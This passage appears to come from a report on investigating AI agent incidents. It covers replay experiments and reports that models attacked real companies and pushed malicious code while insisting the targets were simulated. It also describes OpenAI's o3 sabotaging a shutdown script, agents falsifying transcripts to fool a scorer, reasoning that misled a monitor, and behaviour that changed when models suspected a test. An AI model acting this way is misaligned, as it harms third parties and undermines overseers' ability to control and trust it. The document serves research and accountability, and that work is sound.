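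The interpretability results add a little evidence. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, though no such doubt appeared in the text. In about 4% of follow-up answers, its descriptions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases could mean the model was rationalizing, but they could equally be an accurate description of the text, since the model was writing out a justification. Anthropic regards these findings as inconclusive by themselves, and they would be weak evidence that the model lied.

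### The same offense with a different cause

Claude Opus 4.7 had also attacked a real company, and it had written that the company was real. As expected, more evidence of this made little difference to it, but evidence about permission made a large difference.

| What researchers added | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real site | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | −2 points |
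| A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | 23% | −46 points |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | −69 points |

After the banner, nearly all the remaining contact was reading pages or data. The published percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per version, which would give the banner's effect a margin of error of about 18 points either way. That effect is clearly distinguishable from zero, while the registration record's is not, though a sample of that size could not rule out a modest reduction.

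Opus 4.7's reasoning questioned ownership or authorization unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs. When asked whether it was authorized, the model said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not. It seems to have acted on an assumption about permission that it could have corrected with a little thought. This carelessness is a different fault from continuing regardless of the evidence.

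Re-running also took some of the shine off the internal research model, which had stopped when it recognized a real company. Anthropic had offered this as a hopeful sign. When it replayed the moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. With a fictional company's name in place of the real one, it never did. When researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, it always did. Recognition mattered, then, but the original run had been lucky. How lucky depends on what would have happened next. If every ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of a stop within a hundred actions would be

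1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If instead the model had in effect made up its mind, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Changing the model and keeping the test

Re-running the transcript with other models can inform both people who blame a badly designed test and people who blame the model. Anthropic gave eight other models Mythos 5's transcript up to just before it committed to the package. Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of its own single-turn re-runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined in all of theirs. Their transcript contained the same false statement and the same open connection, so the setup alone did not make the next step inevitable.

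Opus 5 did much worse on the research model's transcript, where it almost never declined. A model's good record in one situation is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another. The substitutes also continued from choices they had not made, and might not have reached that point by themselves.

Some of the causes lie in the model's training, which no transcript shows. Developers train models on alignment environments, including impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these environments out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of the environments. That copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic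 now considers the omission a mistake. An outsider may fairly call the attack the model's own initiative, since nobody asked for it, and still trace part of it to a decision people made about training.

### A second team and a second incident

AISI ran its own experiments on Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the code and had its earlier work compacted into a summary. They then edited the summary to suggest or state that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

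About four edits were enough for Mythos 5 to state, more often than not when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked. Even with 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the team then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any rate in that range is too high. A mitigating factor, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, is that such instructions would normally come in a prompt rather than in the model's summary of its own work.

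Five other models, including two of OpenAI's, also often attacked in situations where they had stated that doing so would hurt real people. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between what models said and what they did remained in just three models, all Anthropic's. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm.

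The team also collected bad arguments that Mythos 5 made. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for a coding agent. Many human programmers keep such a file too, so its likelihood ratio is about one, which makes it little evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion.

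Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events, and the two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent. Still, AISI used a different incident, a different editing method and its own staff, and also found that Mythos 5's statements responded to evidence far more readily than its actions did.

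### When clearer instructions change the behavior

A 2025 argument about whether models resist shutdown depended on the same kind of experiment. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

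Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions conflicted, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They re-ran the setup with a prompt that gave priority to allowing the shutdown, and the models they tested no longer resisted. Palisade later reported that clearer wording made a difference but that some models, including Grok 4, still interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to.

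If adding one sentence to the instructions removes a behavior, the model has no drive strong enough to override a plain order, at least in that setting. This made the alarming interpretation of o3 much less plausible, but it does not show that the vaguer instructions called for sabotage, or even permitted it.

The size of the effect can still help to sort cases. An action that stops once someone clarifies the instructions looks like a misreading of an ambiguous request, and Opus 4.7's attack is close to that. It is much harder to blame the wording for an action that persists through 16 corrections. The same test could help with the Spanish-speaking operator whose agent defaced a victim's bot, a case that the session record left open. An examiner could remove the criminal persona from the agent's instructions, re-run the session and check whether the agent still defaced the bot. If it didn't,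 the operator's words had at least helped to cause the vandalism.

### From cause to responsibility

Several researchers have tried to formalize how re-runs are used to find the step that caused the harm. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step, lets the run continue, and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method has so far been validated only on two artificial models whose causes were known in advance.

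*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser criterion. A language model proposes several replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This works for repairing software, where any fix is welcome, but it is too broad for assigning blame, because at almost every step before a break-in the agent could have stopped and asked its operator instead.

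Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in 2004. If *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before this one became decisive, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + *k*)

In the earlier example, any of the three agents would have stolen the file. One agent's choice becomes decisive only after the other two agents' choices are changed, so *k* is 2 and each agent's degree is 1/3. If 700 agents could each have done it alone, each would have a degree of 1/700, and someone could use so small a number to argue that no agent was to blame.

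The degrees need not add up to one. In Anthropic's tests, the attacks would have been prevented if the internet connection had been sealed or if the model had stopped. Either change was enough by itself, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1 for both. This measure has no fixed total of responsibility to divide, so it can't show what percentage of the harm came from the test and what percentage came from the model.

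Sardianos and colleagues found that the degree of responsibility does not fit their scheme, which uses a later definition of cause. Under that definition, an investigator may hold other events fixed as they actually happened but may not imagine them otherwise, so there are no imagined changes for *k* to count. They instead report how many other agents the investigator had to hold fixed before the effect appeared, and they do not call this responsibility. They also cite an experiment in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments. A court would probably be wise to treat such numbers as descriptions of how an event came about and to decide on blame separately.

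### Replays that are not quite replays

Everything so far assumes that a re-run starts where the original left off. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested that assumption on 24 saved states of an agent benchmark, using a fixed set of rules in place of a model. The saved copies had identical hashes, and when restored with the same random seed, they agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had not stored the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, every state matched.

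A laboratory would have missed the errors if it had checked its copies only against each other or looked only at the final score, which was the same in every condition. No one has yet measured whether errors of this kind change what a real model does. The practical advice is to re-run the unedited version as well and compare it with what actually happened before drawing conclusions from the edits.

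Real incidents are much harder to restore than benchmarks. Nobody can return PyPI, a software maintainer and 15 security scanners to the state they were in on a particular afternoon. The vendor may also have changed the model since, sometimes without announcing it, in which case Sardianos and colleagues would withhold any finding of cause. Anthropic built a simplified version of the route from OpenAI's sandbox to Hugging Face. None of its production models took the route, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This supports the suspicion that rewarded cheating contributed to the July attack, but only indirectly, because OpenAI's models carried out that attack.

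Grading errors are a further problem. Anthropic's experiments produced far more text than people could read, so AI graders decided whether each re-run contained the action. The company has most confidence in comparisons between versions, because a grader's mistakes affect both. For example, if a grader misses a fifth of all attacks, true rates of 70% and 50% are measured as 56% and 40%, and an effect of −20 points shrinks to −16 without changing direction.

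That defense fails if an edit changes the grader's mistakes along with the model's behavior. This is a real risk, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's own monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Having a grader decide only whether the agent uploaded a package is safer than having it judge whether the agent meant any harm.

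### Models that suspect a test

A re-run is itself a test, and the model may recognize it as one. Anthropic built new simulated hacking exercises that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said it believed something about the situation was fake. Because that belief was correct, it is difficult to tell from these runs how the model would behave if it mistook a real situation for a fake one.

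Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. AISI's team found no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5, and thinks this may be partly because the model more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its incident experiments because the model recognized simulations too often for the results to be informative. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), also reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

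A model's awareness of a test matters only as far as it changes what the model does, and that change is seldom measured. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2, in which interpretability tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The criticism is reasonable, and an obvious way to address it is to edit out the clues that reveal the test, resample, and compare how often the model acts the same way with and without them.

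The written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In measurements from the paper reported by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

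Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation, because some models voice the same suspicion in ordinary use. A model that attacks a simulated stranger while insisting that the stranger is fake is behaving as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real strangers. Good behavior in a simulation is weaker evidence. If a model that suspects a test would decline to attack in 95% of re-runs, however it behaves elsewhere, then seeing it decline reveals very little about the original attack.

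## Who gets to examine the evidence

Only people working for the models' developer could have run most of the experiments on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. When a developer's own test goes wrong, the developer holds nearly everything that could explain it.

Some people think this is acceptable as long as developers investigate thoroughly and publish what they find. Others want developers to invite outside researchers to investigate too. A third group expects developers to stop inviting them once an investigation could damage the developers, and wants the law to require access.

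### Developers investigating themselves

A developer knows the most about its own incident and can start investigating the same day, because it has the transcripts, the model, the training records and the engineers who set up the test. After its incidents, Anthropic notified the affected parties, withdrew its first conclusion and released the transcript of Mythos 5's run, so anyone can now dispute its interpretation of that run. An outsider without a developer's access would have needed months to get as far.

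Anthropic's searches are a good test of how complete such an investigation can be. The first search, of 141,006 runs, missed some runs because the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so it found its fourth incident partly because an outside group was going to examine the transcripts.

The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 77 working years at a minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

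Finding all four again is a weaker check than it sounds. If a search catches a fraction *r* of such incidents, independently of one another, its chance of catching all four is *r*⁴. Setting that chance at 5% gives

*r* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A search that misses half of all such incidents could still have passed this check. Even that calculation is generous, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. An outsider could test the search better by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts. If Claude found all of 60 varied fakes, the same calculation would put *r* at about 95% or higher.

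Another weakness is that a Claude model reviewed the millions of transcripts. Mythos 5's reasoning had led one of Anthropic's monitors to judge that nothing real was at stake, and the reviewing model might make the same mistake. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also leaves room for an unknown number of milder cases. None of this suggests bad faith, but readers have to accept Anthropic's choices about what to search, what to search for and what was serious enough to report.

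Other developers have disclosed less information. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper reported it. A company that never searches its transcripts will have no incidents to disclose, so it may look safer than one that searches half a billion of them.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had argued for outside investigations before it took part in one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's July 2026 proposal that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

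The inquiry at OpenAI began the day after METR published the proposal. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was a single two-day visit.

The extra visits were very important to the investigation. For the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in its draft report, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for the agents' message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that recurred in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent, usually the one that had coordinated much of the cheating,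 so a report written after two visits might have missed who was assigning the work.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was fair but also the most likely to have an answer that helped OpenAI.

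The scope excluded three questions from METR's July proposal: whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. An outsider deciding how far to blame the model's own initiative would want answers on all of these.

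The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data from OpenAI but not retrieve it from its systems. They also could not query the research model that had supplied about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Since the investigators could not re-run this model from points in its transcripts, METR's account of the agents' motives rests largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, the same kind of evidence that Anthropic relied on in July and regretted relying on by September.

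### AI analysts reading AI transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the three investigators could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow, and the investigators checked what they could.

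The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects that other errors remain.

One mistake concerned permission. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, thought the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A human investigator would be unlikely to treat the consent of fellow attackers as a possible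 excuse for a break-in. A reader who saw only the analysts' summaries would have been wrong about whether anyone had authorized the act.

About 5% of the attacking agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. Using models from another developer would have reduced the worry that one copy of a model might cover for another, but it would not have prevented ordinary carelessness.

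### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics said that an inquiry on these terms could not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed the questions, paid for the computing and kept the right to remove any non-public information. It would also decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident. One critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested legislation if companies refused.

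METR had anticipated part of this in a footnote to the report. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. Under its standard policy, it took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits.

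That admission is unusually candid and concedes much of the critics' point. METR still published unwelcome findings under these terms, including that agents knew the attack was out of scope and that some had put false entries in their transcripts. It could also describe the scope and terms of its work, such as OpenAI's limit of thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

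Readers are more likely to be misled by what METR could not examine than by what it reported. If agents behaved the same way for two months before the attack, an accurate account of one week could still leave readers believing the attack was an isolated event.

### Broader access, but not always broader disclosure

The agreement that METR signed with Anthropic, announced on September 9, was much more generous.

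| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | Almost all from July 7 to 13 | Wide access, including outside the dates of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees permitted to share confidential information |
| Incidents | One attack | All four from the misconfigured tests |

Eight weeks from the announcement was early November. In late November, METR's updates page listed no report on Anthropic's incidents. This is weak evidence that no such report existed, because the page also omitted the August report on OpenAI.

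In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would see the private material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It was in early talks with several more possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which would add staff who know what an agent attack looks like to its target.

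The arrangement relies on evaluators being able to tell the public enough of what they learn. In an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

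The direction of that change matters to an outsider. If companies withheld examples at random, the private ones would sometimes be more reassuring than the public ones and sometimes less. One review cannot establish a pattern, but it is a reason to discount a developer's published evidence somewhat when the rest is hidden. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms agreed before the broader access began. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

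Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily on a later assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators had a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Research speed is commercially more sensitive than a past break-in, so an incident report might be redacted less. Still, deeper access may mean that a larger share of the evidence stays private, and readers must then trust the evaluator instead of the company.

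In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that the science does not yet support talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Accountants can audit a company's books because they have agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore partly a matter of judgment, and other people need to see the evidence to challenge it. This applies fully to claims about why a model attacked someone, but less to whether a test had a signed scope, which any competent person could check.

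Giving outsiders access creates its own security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access at several developers would be an attractive target, and developers can reasonably insist that it protect transcripts as carefully as they do.

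The strongest practical argument for inviting outsiders is that they sometimes disagree with the company. On the same day in October, AISI and Anthropic published separate assessments of Mythos 5's attack on the software project. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected they were being tested. Someone who read only Anthropic's assessment might not have known about the dispute. AISI did not need an invitation in that case because the runs took place in its own tests and it already had the transcripts.

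### What European law requires

People who want compulsory access argue that a company with something to hide will not invite investigators in. Existing databases of AI incidents depend on volunteers, and Ezell and colleagues note that they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Aviation, by contrast, has formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses. Police can already get a court order for the records of a suspected criminal's agent. The gap is in access to the records of developers and other companies when their agents do harm but nobody is suspected of a crime.

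*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the rules on logs in the European Union's AI Act. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require logging throughout the life of a high-risk system and set a six-month minimum for keeping the logs. They do not prescribe entries for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or task handoffs between agents.

A company that deleted its logs after six months, the legal minimum, would have lost the evidence of one of Anthropic's incidents before finding it. The early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the break-in in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find the transcript until August.

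The logging duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, applies from August 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so Article 73 may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

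Even then, few of the incidents of 2026 would clearly fall under it. The duty applies only to certain kinds of harm, such as injury or serious property damage, so an intrusion without such harm does not trigger it. The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Several of the agents in these cases were running unreleased models in hacking tests, and were not products such as hiring software or medical devices.

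Article 55 is a better fit. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code's commitment on incidents the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject. It recognizes that companies cannot reconstruct everything afterward and have to collect some information in advance. The third draft of the code called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis", but when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what evidence to use. An honest root cause analysis of the Hugging Face attack would have to mention the test, but a company could write one without revealing who had approved the test or what its limits were.

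### California's reporting law and the federal subpoenas

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot read the individual reports, but the office must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027.

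The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack appears to meet none of these criteria.

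The remaining category comes closer to covering this incident. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer they believed was reading their transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. If the model was large enough for the law to cover it, one could reasonably argue that the incident was reportable. A lawyer for the company could answer that a few small falsifications inside a test did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

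The exception for evaluations makes sense because researchers who deliberately tempt a model to deceive them should not have to notify the state each time it does. But the developer is the first to decide whether the exception applies. If it decides that the deception happened in a test the exception covers, the state receives no report that would prompt it to question that decision.

SB 53 does not give victims or outside investigators a right to transcripts. If a developer redacts the safety documents it must publish under the law, it has to describe the character of the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. No similar duty covers the logs of a test that goes wrong.

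Federal investigators have wider powers to demand records, but use them case by case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). Axios ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", October 2026) reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

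A subpoena overcomes the main weakness of an invitation, because the company cannot choose the dates or limit the questions to seven. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may care more about what a company told its customers than about why an agent attacked a stranger. It can get only records that still exist, and executives who expect a penalty will speak less freely than OpenAI's nine researchers apparently did with METR. California's suit against OpenAI could bring out more records through the exchange of evidence before trial, but that may take years, and a settlement could leave much of the material private.

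### A report form for agents

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an agent security incident should contain. They mainly discuss attacks on agents, such as planted instructions, but they suggest that their description of an agent could also be used when the agent did the harm, and they mention the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

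They treat an incident as a path with many steps. A report would include the logs of inputs, reasoning and actions that Ezell and colleagues proposed, along with each time the agent's memory was read or written. It would separate the tools the agent could have used from those it did use, and the freedom its designers intended from the freedom it had at the time. If a person pressed "approve" before an agent's faulty code went live, for example, the report should show that. For delegated tasks, it would identify who or what started the action, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each tool call.

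These last entries would help most in separating operator misuse from the model's own initiative. In the Hugging Face attack, they would have helped trace an assignment back through the message board to another agent. In the OALABS case, they would have shown whose account the agent was using, though not that an intruder had copied it.

Pustozerova and colleagues also consider how people might abuse a reporting system. An attacker could cause an incident at a rival company to force it to disclose trade secrets. An attacker who knew the form could design an attack that left no trace in the required fields, and an agent that helped to file the report might conceal or leak information. The researchers therefore distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce the incident and for courts.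 The form is preliminary, and they have not settled which fields should be mandatory.

Fear of exposure can also lead companies to report too little. The paper's counterexample is European aviation, where the law provides for both compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes names from reports, and protects people who report from punishment. AI companies might accept something similar for honest mistakes in tests. Such protection would be harder to justify for a company that ignored repeated warnings, so it would need limits.

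### No duty to state whether a test was approved

None of these rules expressly requires a report to state whether the harmful activity was part of an approved test. The AI Act's logging articles do not mention it, and an FTC subpoena covers whatever the agency requests. The elements that Pustozerova and colleagues single out include identities, permissions and the origin of an action, but not whether anyone had approved a test or what its scope was.

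SB 53 again comes closest, because it requires a report to state whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. If OpenAI had filed a report on the July attack, California would have learned that the attack came from inside the company. But internal use also includes an employee's use of a coding assistant and an unauthorized experiment, so a "yes" would not establish that anyone had approved a test.

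A few more lines on the form would fill the gap. The developer could state there whether the agent was taking part in a test and whether the owner of the damaged system had consented, and attach any test record like Northfield's.
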